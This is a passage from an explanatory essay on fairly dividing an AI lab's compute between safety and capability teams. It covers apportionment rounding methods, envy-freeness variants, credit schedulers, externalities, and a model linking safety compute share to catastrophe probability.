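| Safety's first cluster | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Capability's first | 0 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Capability's second | 1.25 | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| Capability's third | 2.5 | 3.125 | 3.75 |
| Clusters for safety and capability | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 3 |

Jefferson's method scores a team by what it would have after the award, which puts a team with a small entitlement at a disadvantage because even one cluster is large relative to that entitlement. Adams's method counts only what the team has now, so a team with nothing always goes ahead of a team with something. Webster's method falls between these two.

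With two teams and $m$ clusters, the safety team is guaranteed a cluster under Jefferson's method only if its entitlement exceeds $1/(m+1)$. Under Webster's or Hamilton's method, its entitlement must exceed $1/(2m)$. For three clusters, these thresholds are 25 percent and 16.7 percent. A safety team entitled to 6 percent would get a cluster only if the lab had at least 16 clusters under Jefferson's method, 9 under Webster's or Hamilton's, or 2 under Adams's. An executive who knows the number of clusters before choosing the method can therefore often decide whether the safety team gets one.

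Another defect of Hamilton's method is that a team can lose a cluster when the lab buys more hardware. Suppose two capability teams are each entitled to three-sevenths of the pool and a safety team to one-seventh. With ten clusters, the capability teams are due 4.29 each and the safety team 1.43. The safety team has the largest fractional part, so it gets the spare cluster and ends up with two. With eleven clusters, the capability teams are due 4.71 each and the safety team 1.57. The capability teams now get the two spare clusters, and the safety team drops to one.

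Rounding errors also add up if the lab divides the clusters separately each quarter. Over five quarters with three clusters each, safety is due 3 of the 15 allotments. Jefferson's method gives it none, and the other three methods give it 5. If the lab instead carries each team's count over between quarters, Adams's, Webster's and Jefferson's methods all give safety 3.

### Envy-freeness up to one cluster

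When clusters differ, the lab also has to decide which ones each team gets. Exact envy-freeness can be impossible even with equal entitlements. If two teams want the only cluster, the team without it will envy the other. Researchers therefore use weaker conditions, such as envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). A division is EF1 if, whenever one team envies another, ignoring a single item in the other's share when comparing the two shares would eliminate the envy.

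Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, extended this to unequal entitlements. Their condition is that for every two teams $i$ and $j$, if $j$ has any clusters, one of them, $g$, satisfies

$$\frac{v_i(A_i)}{w_i}\ \ge\ \frac{v_i(A_j\setminus\{g\})}{w_j},$$

where $A_j\setminus\{g\}$ is team $j$'s share without $g$. With additive valuations, the lab can always meet this condition by letting teams take turns choosing. Each pick goes to the team with the lowest $t/w$, and that team takes its favourite remaining cluster.

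For example, five clusters might have these values:

| Cluster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to capability | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 28 |
| Worth to safety | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 23 |

Both teams start with a score of zero, so the lab needs a tie-break. If capability goes first, it takes cluster 1, safety takes cluster 2, and capability takes the other three. Safety then has 5 points, more than the 4.6 it is due, and feels no weighted envy. Capability has 22 points, just under its due of 22.4, and envies safety slightly, but only because of cluster 2. If safety goes first, it takes cluster 1 and leaves capability with 18 points. This also satisfies the condition, because capability's envy disappears if cluster 1 is ignored.

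To see why the procedure works, take any two teams $i$ and $j$, and ignore $j$'s first pick. When $j$ makes its pick number $r+1$, it has the lowest score, so $r/w_j\le t_i/w_i$. Team $i$ has therefore already made at least $r\,w_i/w_j$ picks. It values each of them at least as highly as anything $j$ takes afterwards, since it could have taken that instead. Each later pick by $j$ can then be matched with $w_i/w_j$ of an earlier pick by $i$, without using any part of a pick twice. Adding up the matches gives

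$$v_i(A_i)\ \ge\ \frac{w_i}{w_j}\,v_i(A_j\setminus\{g\}),$$

where $g$ is $j$'s first pick.

For identical clusters, this procedure is Adams's method, so it favours small teams. *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, a review by Suksompong, gives an example with ten identical items, nine parties of weight 1 and one of weight 100. Weighted EF1 requires giving each party exactly one item, because otherwise some party with nothing would envy a party with at least two. If the party of weight 100 were a lab's capability team, it would be entitled to 92 percent of the compute but get only a tenth. Proportionality up to one good, which allows a party to fall short of its proportional share by at most one item, would give that team at least nine of the ten items, so no division satisfies both conditions.

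*Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong, 2021) explains the conflict using a family of fairness conditions. Each party compares shares after removing a fraction $x$ of an item's value from the other party's share and adding $1-x$ of that value to its own. Setting $x$ to 1 gives weighted EF1 and Adams's method, one half gives Webster's, and zero gives Jefferson's. Each condition can always be met alone, but for any two there are cases in which no division satisfies both. Dividing unlike clusters therefore still requires choosing between rounding rules.

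The weighted Nash rule doesn't settle the choice either. With seven identical clusters and entitlements of 20 and 80 percent, it gives safety one cluster and capability six, because $1^{0.2}\times 6^{0.8}$ is slightly more than $2^{0.2}\times 5^{0.8}$. Adams's method gives safety two and capability five.

Weighted EF1 can be impossible when one party can use only a limited number of items. Suksompong describes two parties with entitlements in the ratio 1 to 2 and six items. The smaller party values all six equally, while the larger has a use for only one. If the smaller party gets two or more, the larger has weighted envy even after ignoring one of them, although it has everything it can use. If the smaller party gets at most one, it has weighted envy even after ignoring one of the larger party's items.

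### When one cluster is a third of the pool

How much protection EF1 gives depends on the size of the largest cluster. For two teams with additive valuations, the weighted condition rearranges to

$$v_i(A_i)\ \ge\ w_i\,\bigl(v_i(M)-v_i(g)\bigr).$$

If the ignored cluster is worth 1 percent of the pool, a safety team entitled to 20 percent is guaranteed 19.8 percent. If the cluster is worth a third of the pool, the safety team is guaranteed only 13.3 percent, and a capability team entitled to 80 percent is guaranteed 53.3 percent.

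EF1 protects each team less when there are more teams. Suppose a safety team and two capability teams have equal entitlements, and the pool contains two clusters worth a third each and three worth a ninth each. EF1 permits a division that gives each capability team a large cluster and a small one, and gives safety the remaining small one. Safety then gets a ninth of the pool instead of a third, but the division satisfies EF1 because safety would not envy either capability team if that team's large cluster were ignored. With four teams and three equal clusters, EF1 permits one team to get nothing.

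Another approach is to lower the target for each team. A team's maximin share is the most it could be sure of getting if it divided the clusters into *n* bundles, one per team, and received the worst one. With three identical clusters, this is one cluster for two teams and nothing for four. Even with only three teams and additive valuations, it is sometimes impossible to give every team its maximin share. *The Golden Ratio* (Hosseini and Pathak, 2026) reports that a division giving every team at least seven-ninths of its maximin share always exists. It also proves that EF1 is compatible with a weaker target, which is calculated the same way but with about 1.62*n* bundles, or eight for five teams.

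When teams have unequal entitlements, the maximin share has several versions, which can differ on whether a small team is due anything. One version, the weighted maximin share, is based on the whole-cluster division that comes closest to the entitlements. For a safety team entitled to 20 percent of three clusters, it is half a cluster, which in practice means one. Another version, the AnyPrice share, is what a team could be sure of buying with its entitlement as a budget if someone else set the prices, which must add up to the whole pool. If each cluster is priced at a third of the pool, a budget of 20 percent buys nothing, so the safety team's share is zero. The AnyPrice share nevertheless has the better general guarantee. According to Suksompong, a lab can always give every team three-fifths of its AnyPrice share, but with *n* teams it cannot in general guarantee each more than 1/*n* of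 its weighted maximin share.

### Envy-freeness up to any good

A stricter condition, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), requires that no team envy another's share once any single item is removed from it, even the least valuable. This rules out the division that leaves safety with a ninth of the pool, because a capability team would still have a third without its small cluster, and safety would still envy it. Giving each capability team a large cluster and safety all three small ones satisfies EFX, since each team then has a third of the pool.

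*EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) partly answered one of the field's main open questions, whether such a division always exists. It gives a case with three parties and eight items in which no complete division is EFX. The parties' valuations have diminishing returns, because the items share features and a second copy of a feature adds nothing. Eight items is the minimum for a counterexample with three parties. Akrami and colleagues first found one with the help of a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to large logic problems, and then found a symmetric version that people can check by hand.

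With additive valuations, EFX divisions always exist for up to three parties. In November 2026, Hosseini and Pathak still described it as an open question whether they always exist for any number of parties. But with unequal entitlements, weighted EFX can fail even for two parties with additive valuations. Suksompong's example has only four items and entitlements in the ratio 3 to 4. A lab with entitlements of 20 and 80 percent therefore can't assume that a weighted EFX division exists.

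EFX can also waste compute. Suppose two teams with equal entitlements both value a large cluster at 2. There are also two small clusters, one that only safety's software can run on and one that only capability's can. Each is worth 1 to the team that can use it and nothing to the other. The natural division gives each team the small cluster it can use and gives one of them the large cluster too. EFX forbids this, because the other team would prefer the large cluster alone to its own small one. One team must take only the large cluster and the other must take both small ones, including the one it cannot use. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, show that EFX can force an inefficient division even when every item is worth something to everyone. In their example, which has four parties and eight items, EFX requires whoever gets either of the two largest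 items to hold nothing else.

### Whole tasks in fixed ratios

Dominant resource fairness, the rule for tasks that use resources in fixed ratios, can also allocate fractions of a task. With entitlements of 20 and 80 percent, the pool of 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory supported one safety task and 2.67 capability tasks. Rounding down to one safety task and two capability tasks leaves idle two processors that the safety team could use.

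In *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, Parkes, Procaccia and Shah study tasks that a team must run whole or not at all. Their procedure adds one task at a time, always choosing the task that keeps the highest dominant share as low as possible. If each team's share is divided by its entitlement, the first two tasks go to capability, raising its adjusted share to 0.42 and then 0.83, and the third goes to safety, raising its adjusted share to 1.11. Two processors then remain, too few for a third capability task, so safety gets two more tasks.

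Safety ends up with three tasks instead of one, and capability with two instead of 2.67. Capability is no worse off than with its own 80 percent of the machines, which could also run only two whole tasks. Parkes and colleagues show that the procedure is efficient and limits envy to one task. They also prove that no rule for allocating whole tasks can have both properties and be truthful.

### Experiments with a minimum size

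Dividing the pool more finely does not help when a small share is worth disproportionately little. Suppose the value of a share is the square of its size, so that half the pool is worth a quarter of the whole. With entitlements of 20 and 80 percent, weighted proportionality requires

$$x_S\ge\sqrt{0.2}\approx 44.7\%\quad\text{and}\quad x_C\ge\sqrt{0.8}\approx 89.4\%,$$

which add up to 134 percent of the pool. For *n* teams with equal entitlements, the requirements add up to $\sqrt n$ pools, so ten teams would need more than three.

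Envy-freeness can still be achieved. With equal entitlements, halving the pool leaves neither team envious. With entitlements of 20 percent for safety and 80 percent for capability, weighted envy-freeness requires $x_C^2/0.8=x_S^2/0.2$, so capability gets two-thirds of the pool and safety one-third. The same entitlements gave safety only 5.9 percent when value was the square root of compute. But safety values its third at only 11 percent of the whole pool, and capability values its two-thirds at only 44 percent, so both teams get less than their entitlements even though neither has weighted envy. The proof that envy-freeness implies proportionality fails here because the parts together are worth less than the whole.

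When experiments are all-or-nothing, a division can be envy-free and still useless to both teams. Suppose two teams with equal entitlements share a pool of 100 machines, and each needs 60 to run its experiment and gets no value from fewer. Halving the pool creates no envy, but neither team can use its 50 machines. The same is true of any pool smaller than 120. Giving one team 60 machines would let it run its experiment without making the other worse off, since 40 machines are as useless to the other team as 50. But the second team would then envy the first, so the only envy-free divisions are those in which neither experiment runs.

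In a related open question, Suksompong asks whether a division can always satisfy some useful version of weighted envy-freeness when each extra item adds at least as much value to a larger bundle as to a smaller one.

### Taking turns

Taking turns with the whole pool can restore both guarantees if value adds up over time. If value is the square of compute, a constant fifth of the pool gives the safety team only 4 percent of the value it would get from having the whole pool all the time. Having the whole pool for a fifth of the time gives it 20 percent. The capability team has the pool for the other four fifths of the time and gets 80 percent.

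A team can also take its turn on only part of the pool. Suppose the safety team is entitled to 20 of 100 machines and its experiment takes 60 machines for 60 days. Over 180 days its entitlement comes to 3,600 machine-days, which is what the experiment needs. The capability team gets the other 40 machines during the run and all 100 for the remaining 120 days, or 80 percent of the total machine-days.

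This schedule can fail even when there are enough machine-days for everyone. If a capability run takes 60 machines for 100 uninterrupted days and starts after day 50, it leaves gaps of 50 and 30 days, both too short for the safety experiment. The lab has to plan both runs together or be able to pause one and resume it later. If a safety experiment needs 60 machines for 200 days, the team's entitlement allows only one every 600 days, and the model it meant to study might be obsolete before the team's turn came.

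### Lotteries

Under a lottery, access to the pool depends on chance instead of waiting. If safety has a 20 percent chance of getting the whole pool each quarter, its expected value is 20 percent of the pool's value, however steeply value rises with compute. But it has a 41 percent chance of getting nothing for a whole year, or 78 percent if its entitlement is 6 percent. If an experiment needs two consecutive quarters, a safety team with a 20 percent chance in each draw has only a 4 percent chance of winning both. The lab would have to allocate half-years instead, leaving fewer draws for a team's luck to even out.

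With three identical clusters, a lottery can give safety one cluster with 60 percent probability, so that it gets its due of 0.6 clusters on average. The other 40 percent of the time, capability gets all three, which violates weighted EF1. Suksompong reports that a lottery with no weighted envy before the draw can still guarantee a weaker condition afterwards, under which moving one item from the envied share to the envious party's share would remove the envy. Among conditions that subtract a fraction of an item's value from the envied share and add a fraction to the envious party's, such a lottery cannot always guarantee a stronger one.

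### Saving unused compute as credits

Credits let a team lend compute it doesn't need and claim it back later. In Karma, a 2023 scheduler by Vuppalapati and colleagues, each team is guaranteed a set fraction of its share every round. The rest goes first to the teams that have received least so far. A team gains credits when others borrow compute it has donated, and loses credits when it borrows.

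In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) use an example with three parties who each contribute one unit per round. In lab terms, two capability teams want two units every round, while a safety team wants nothing for two rounds and then six units.

| Team | Without memory | Total | With credits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each capability team | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 |
| Safety | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |

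Under a rule without memory, the safety team lends two units and never gets them back. Under a credit-fair rule, it enters the third round with two credits, which together with its own unit entitle it to the whole pool. Zahedi and Freeman find that Karma doesn't always repay such loans. They also find that it can leave a team worse off than if it had kept its own machines, unless the team is guaranteed its full share every round. Their own rule, LendRecoup, avoids both problems and is efficient, but it is truthful only for teams that consider only the current round. They prove that no anonymous rule can be credit-fair, efficient and fully truthful.

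These results assume that each unit is worth the same to a team until the team has all it wants. If the safety team's experiment needs at least four units, the team spends its credits on the three it gets back but gains nothing from them. A team also can't use credits to free machines in the middle of a long run, and two lenders can't both claim the whole pool in the same quarter.

In other versions, teams bid their credits. A team can then give way when its work can wait and outbid the others when it can't, which *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) presents as an advantage over turn-taking. According to *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), such systems suit resources that people share often, for instance daily, and indefinitely. A quarterly compute budget gives a team only four rounds a year, and the team may not last long enough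 to use what it saved. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team less than a year after announcing it, so the team would have lost any compute it had saved for the fourth year.

Credits also lose value as the compute pool grows. If a lab records them in hours and its pool doubles in six months, credits saved today will by then be worth half as large a fraction of the pool. Recording credits as fractions of the pool avoids this, but then the lab owes more hours than it borrowed.

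### Pooling shares

Teams that need the same experiment can combine their shares. If value is the square of compute, two safety teams that each have a tenth of the pool will each get 1 percent of the whole pool's value by working separately. A joint run on a fifth of the pool is worth 4 percent to each team if both can use all the results. Combining shares doesn't help if the teams need different experiments, or if their combined share is still too small, as when two safety teams with 10 machines each need 60 for an experiment.

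The safety teams could reach 60 machines by joining a capability team's run, provided that both sides can answer their questions with the same run. The capability team would then contribute most of the machines and probably have most of the say over the design. If the safety teams wanted a change that would slow the run, they would have to persuade the capability team, even though they had also contributed compute.

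## When one team's compute affects another team's work

A safety team that joins a capability team's run benefits from machines it wasn't allocated. Proportionality and envy-freeness both leave out this benefit because they use a valuation $v_i(A_i)$ that depends only on team $i$'s own share.

A lab's safety and capability teams each have reasons to care how much compute the other gets. A safety team may want capability research to get less, because slower progress leaves more time to find problems. It may also want capability research to get more, because it needs strong models to study and to work with. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes an opposing view, that researchers can do much or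 most of the important safety work with theory and older models such as GPT-2, while progress in capability mostly adds new dangers. Safety work can also make models stronger, so a capability team may benefit from compute given to the safety team.

### Values over the whole division

Economists call such effects externalities. Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang (2013), in *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, give each team a separate valuation for what every other team holds. If $V_{i,j}(A_j)$ is what the share $A_j$ is worth to team $i$ when team $j$ has it, then the whole division is worth

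$$V_i(A)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}V_{i,j}(A_j)$$

to team $i$. A division is now proportional if every team values it at no less than 1/*n* of the division that team would like best.

Suppose the pool is 100 interchangeable hours, and the safety team values each of its own hours at 1 point and each of the capability team's at $b$ points. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, the safety team would most like to have everything, which is worth 100 points, so it is due 50. With $s$ hours of its own, it needs

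$$s+b(100-s)\ge 50,\quad\text{so}\quad s\ge\frac{50-100b}{1-b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.2, 37.5 hours are enough. If $b$ is 0.5, the safety team gets its due without any compute at all.

*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* (2018) criticises this definition for responding so little to externalities. In the example, the safety team's benchmark is 50 points whether $b$ is 0 or 0.9. The paper instead proposes the "average share", which is the value of the whole pool to a team, averaged over every team that could hold it. The safety team would have 100 points if it held the pool and $100b$ if the capability team did, so its average share is $50(1+b)$ points. The safety team needs 50 hours to reach that share, whatever the value of $b$ below 1.

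Brânzei and colleagues assume that no team loses from another's compute, and warn that negative externalities invalidate some of their results. For example, if $b$ is −0.2, the safety team needs 58.3 hours to reach 50 points. If the capability team cares only about its own share, it needs 50 hours, so no proportional division exists. *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2023) rewrites valuations so that none are negative. Adding 0.2 points to every hour, whoever holds it, adds 20 points to every division and leaves the safety team's ranking of divisions unchanged. But the safety team then needs only 50 hours for a proportional share, down from 58.3, because proportionality depends on where zero is on the scale. The average share requires 50 hours on either scale.

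### Changing places

Envy also has to become a comparison between whole divisions. Team $i$ has "swap envy" towards team $j$ if it would prefer the division in which the two exchange shares and everyone else keeps theirs. Avoiding this requires

$$V_{i,i}(A_i)+V_{i,j}(A_j)\ \ge\ V_{i,i}(A_j)+V_{i,j}(A_i).$$

Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, independently arrived at the same condition and traced it to Foley (1967), who asked people to imagine changing places with one another.

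A division without ordinary envy can fail this test. Suppose the safety team has the 50 old chips, the capability team has the 50 new ones, and the safety team again values either share at 50 points. Suppose also that each new chip the capability team holds reduces the safety team's total by 0.2 points, because those chips train the models that create new dangers, while old chips have no such effect. The safety team then has $50-10=40$ points, and would have 50 after an exchange. If each new chip the capability team holds instead added 0.2 points to the safety team's total, the safety team would have 60 points and would lose 10 by exchanging.

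Cut-and-choose still works for two teams if the cutter takes both shares into account. If the lab lines up the new chips before the old ones, the safety team should cut after 45.8 new chips. The capability team takes those, and the safety team gets 4.2 new chips and all 50 old ones. The safety team then has 45 points, the same as if the teams swapped pieces, and the capability team has the piece it prefers. If values change smoothly along the pool, there is always a cut that makes the two assignments equally good for the cutter. Moving the cut from one end of the pool to the other swaps the two assignments, so the cutter must value them equally somewhere in between.

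When all compute is identical, equal shares always pass the test, because exchanging them changes nothing. But a team can still be badly off. If the safety team loses 3 points for every hour the capability team has, a division into 50 hours each leaves the safety team at −100 points, both before and after an exchange. The safety team wants the capability team to use less compute, perhaps by leaving chips idle or giving them to customers, but exchanging shares cannot achieve that. Freedom from swap envy protects a team from getting the worse place, but not from harm that another team does with an equal share.

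### Three or more teams

With at least three teams, a division can be free of swap envy and still give one of them nothing of value. For example, a safety team might benefit only if capability team A had the old cluster and capability team B had the new one. If A has the new cluster and B has the old one, the safety team gains nothing by swapping shares with either. Brânzei and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, swap stability, under which no team would benefit if any two teams swapped shares, including two other teams. They prove that every swap-stable division of the whole pool is proportional. Under this condition, though, a team can object to how two others share compute even when both of them are content.

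A swap-stable division always exists if values change continuously along the pool, and it takes at most $(n-1)n^2$ cuts, or 900 for ten teams. The proof divides the pool into *n* pieces that are equal under every one of the teams' valuations, so it doesn't matter which team gets which piece. If everyone can see the types of chip, an equal split of each type has the same effect.

Such a division is hard to find when the types are hidden. Brânzei and colleagues prove that if a mediator must ask separately about the value of time held by each team, no finite procedure is sure to find even a proportional division for two teams. A mediator can guarantee each of *n* teams $1/n^2$ of its best outcome, which is a quarter for two teams. But if the mediator can ask how a team would most like to divide a stretch of time among all the teams, and what that division would be worth to it, every proportional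 procedure for ordinary cake cutting works again.

Velez studies a setting where each party receives one indivisible object and part of a divisible budget. In a lab, each team might get one cluster and some spare hours. A division without swap envy exists if the hours can compensate teams for getting a less attractive cluster, and if no team cares which of the others holds what. Velez shows why the second condition matters with an example that translates into three teams:

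- Team 1 doesn't mind which cluster it gets, but loses the equivalent of 2 hours if team 2 gets cluster G.
- Team 2 values having G at 1 hour.
- Team 3 cares only about how many spare hours it gets.

Team 3 must have at least as many hours as any other team, or it would want to swap, and team 1 must have as many as team 3 for the same reason. Team 2 therefore has no more hours than either, so it must have G, or it would want to swap with the team that does. It must also have at most 1 hour fewer than team 1, or it would want to swap with team 1. But then team 1 would gain 2 hours' worth by taking G from team 2 and lose at most 1 hour, so team 1 has swap envy. Every division therefore leaves some team with swap envy. This is a serious limitation in a lab, where a safety team probably cares whether the largest cluster goes to a capability team or to another safety team.

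Large positive effects can make a division without swap envy wasteful. Suppose capability research produces models so useful that the safety team values each hour of the capability team's compute at 1.5 points and each of its own hours at 1. An equal split creates no swap envy, but both teams would prefer to give all the compute to capability research. Velez shows that, in a similar model with *n* parties, a division without swap envy is never wasteful if a unit held by one party is always worth less than $1/(n-1)$ of a unit to any other. This limit is 1 for two teams and a quarter for five.

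When compute must be assigned in whole clusters, a weaker guarantee is again needed, even if teams care only a little about each other's compute. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) allows one team's items to help or harm another team. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (2026) defines a division as envy-free up to *c* items if, whenever one team wants to swap shares with another, removing some *c* or fewer items from the two shares would end that wish.

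### Trading compute for release dates

Teams affect each other through release dates as well as compute. A safety team that can delay a release for a review has something to trade for compute, because a capability team may mind a delay much more than losing a small part of its compute.

Suppose the safety team has the right to a week-long review. The review is worth 3 points to the safety team, and the capability team loses 12 points from it. Five hours of compute are worth 5 points to either team. If the safety team gives up the review for five hours of the capability team's compute, it gains 2 points and the capability team gains 7. An auditor who looked only at compute might conclude that the capability team had received less than its due, even though that team prefers the new arrangement.

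A trade can benefit both sides without slowing any release if the safety team does good work with the compute. This is a reply to the objection that a safety team that never delays a release may be giving the company good publicity for little in return. On this view, labs tolerate safety research while it uses few resources and withdraw their support once it is large enough to affect releases, and OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team is an example.

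The trade also affects people who have no part in it. The two teams gain 9 points between them, but the public loses 20 if the review would have prevented that much harm to it. Neither fairness guarantee covers this loss, because the public isn't one of the parties dividing the compute.

### The split as a means of reducing risk

Gan's model starts from the public's interest instead of the teams'. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when AI outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. With the reference split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, this period lasts 18 months.

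Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, which reduces the monthly hazard of catastrophe:

$$\lambda=\bigl[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\bigr]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is the level of capability and $\dot F$ is its rate of increase. The first term is the danger of each month spent at a given level, since a model in use has repeated opportunities to cause harm. The second is the danger of each step up, which doesn't depend on how long the step takes. Slower progress therefore increases the first kind of exposure but not the second, and knowledge reduces both in the same proportion.

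Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves every later hazard. Safety research takes about eight months to do this at the reference share of compute and about six months at 14.8 percent. The improvement is modest because Gan assumes that half of the learning continues without dedicated compute, while the other half rises with the square root of dedicated compute.

The probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the total hazard over the whole period. At the reference split, the probability is 75 percent and $H$ is 1.39. At a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, the probability is 57.7 percent and $H$ is 0.86.

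Changing safety's share just once achieves most of the extra gain from spending early. If safety gets 25.8 percent of all compute until AI has made 30 percent of its capability gains, and 5 percent after that, the probability falls to 52.1 percent, compared with 51 percent when the share changes in twelve stages. In all these cases, capability research keeps half of the compute, and customers receive 11.5 percent less service during the period than they otherwise would.

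All these results depend on assumed risks of catastrophe, 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under stricter regulation, which Gan took from Lifland and colleagues, who gave them only "for the sake of example." To set the productivity of safety research, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause lowered it only to 50 percent, the best twelve-stage rule would leave a 58.1 percent chance of catastrophe. If the probability at full speed were 5 percent instead of 75, the same approach would lower it to 2.6 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the period. If it continued, starting at the level it had reached by then, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would leave the probability above 99 percent.

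### Who gives up the compute

Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they receive but doesn't delay advances in capability. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate before each new capability level. Gan finds that, starting from a safety share of 14.8 percent, a small increase removes 25 percent more hazard if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

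Slowing capability research also hurts customers, because it delays the end of the period, when the half of the lab's compute that this research was using becomes available for something else. If customers can use all of it, their share rises to 95 percent, so they lose a lot of compute with each month of delay. Taking compute for safety from customers then does less harm than taking it from capability research. If customers can't use more than 45 percent, delay mainly postpones better models, and taking the compute from capability research does less harm.

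The break-even point follows from Gan's assumption that the value of services rises with the square root of the compute behind them. With safety at 14.8 percent, customers have 35.2 percent of compute before the period ends. Capability research is the cheaper source if finishing would raise the value of their services by less than about 34 percent. If $i_c$ is the customers' share afterwards, this means

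$$\sqrt{\frac{i_c}{0.352}}<1.343,\quad\text{so}\quad i_c<63.5\%.$$

This threshold varies by lab. If capability research began with 65 percent of compute instead of 50, the threshold would be 97.4 percent, so capability research would be the better source of extra safety compute however much customers could use. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But Gan's estimate of the research share includes free users and internal use, so the true share could be low enough to reverse the conclusion.

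Whether the teams have anything to dispute also depends on where the safety team's extra compute comes from. If it is diverted from serving customers, the research pool grows and the capability team loses no hours. If it comes out of capability research, the capability team loses whatever the safety team gains, and the two guarantees become relevant.

### When safety work speeds up capability

Gan also considers safety work that advances capability, counting each hour of it as a fifth of an hour of capability research. Lifland and colleagues use the same ratio. In their proposal, the 25 percent of compute reserved for safety advances capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on it, which doubles the 5 percent that remains for capability research. Partly for this reason, they would make companies publish the safety work, so a company that did capability research labeled as safety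 work would pay for all the compute and share the results with its competitors. They would also start with a minimum for safety of about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless if companies misused all of it, and raise it only if the work produced safety results without too much progress in capability.

In Gan's model, this side effect raises the probability of catastrophe less than the regulator's not knowing about it does. A regulator who must choose a constant safety share before learning how safety research works chooses 14.5 percent, again taking the extra compute from customers. The probability of catastrophe is then 58.1 percent if safety work doesn't advance capability and 58.7 percent if it does. But faster progress brings customers better models sooner, so they lose less from the same safety share. A regulator who knew this in advance could give safety more compute and lower the probability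 to about 53.2 percent.

Gan's baseline leaves out the opposite effect, from capability to safety, because Gan assumes that an hour of safety work teaches as much with a weak model as with a strong one. Gan finds that safety compute should normally fall relative to customers' compute as the period goes on. This reverses only if safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive by the end. Someone could well expect such an increase if they think safety research depends on frontier models, but not if they think older models are enough.

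Lifland and colleagues care most about slowing progress late in the period, when the danger is greater and AI systems are more useful for alignment research. A lab could reconcile this with Gan's result by spending heavily on safety early and slowing capability research later. But when Gan allows customers to lose more services, the best rules slow capability research mostly at the start, so the two analyses differ on when extra time is most valuable.

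### A fair share and the best share

An entitlement sets what each team is due, whereas the best split for the public depends on how much danger safety work can remove and how much people will give up to remove it. The table shows how far the safety share in Gan's model depends on how much people will give up. Capability research keeps half of all compute in every row, and the shares don't change during the period.

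| Services customers give up | Safety's share of all compute | Safety's share of the research pool | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9.1% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 22.8% | 57.7% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 40.9% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 47.8% | 31.2% |

A safety team entitled to 20 percent of the research pool would get less than its entitlement in the first row and more in the others. The best share could also be close to zero. If the lab learned nothing from safety research, moving compute from capability to safety research would increase the danger, because AI would spend longer at each risky level without becoming any safer.

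The case for a guaranteed share is that whoever chooses the split may misjudge the risk. In Gan's model, the regulator wants only to reduce the chance of catastrophe within fixed limits, and the lab has no aims of its own. Real executives also want to stay ahead of their rivals. Executives who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent would expect giving up 11.5 percent of services to lower it by about 2.4 percentage points. Those who put it at 75 percent would expect the same loss to lower it by 24 points. The first group could reasonably refuse to give up the services, and if they were wrong about the risk, the public would bear much of the harm. A guaranteed share protects some safety work without requiring the safety team to persuade executives every quarter.

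The two-stage rule gives safety 34 percent of the research pool at first and 9.1 percent later, so a fixed share of 20 percent would be too small at first and then too large. In Gan's baseline, however, even a constant share achieves most of the possible reduction in the probability of catastrophe. It lowers that probability by 17.3 points, compared with 24 for the twelve-stage rule, when customers give up the same amount under both. This supports guaranteeing safety a share of roughly the right size, but only if safety research is productive.

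A lab could also guarantee the safety team a share that changes on a schedule, such as 34 percent of the research pool until the lab's models reach a stated level of capability and 9 percent afterwards. Gan suggests using such observable milestones. The safety team could still calculate what it was due, and executives could give it more if they found unexpected dangers. But a capability team would gain compute as soon as the lab declared the milestone reached, so someone outside that team should decide when it has been.
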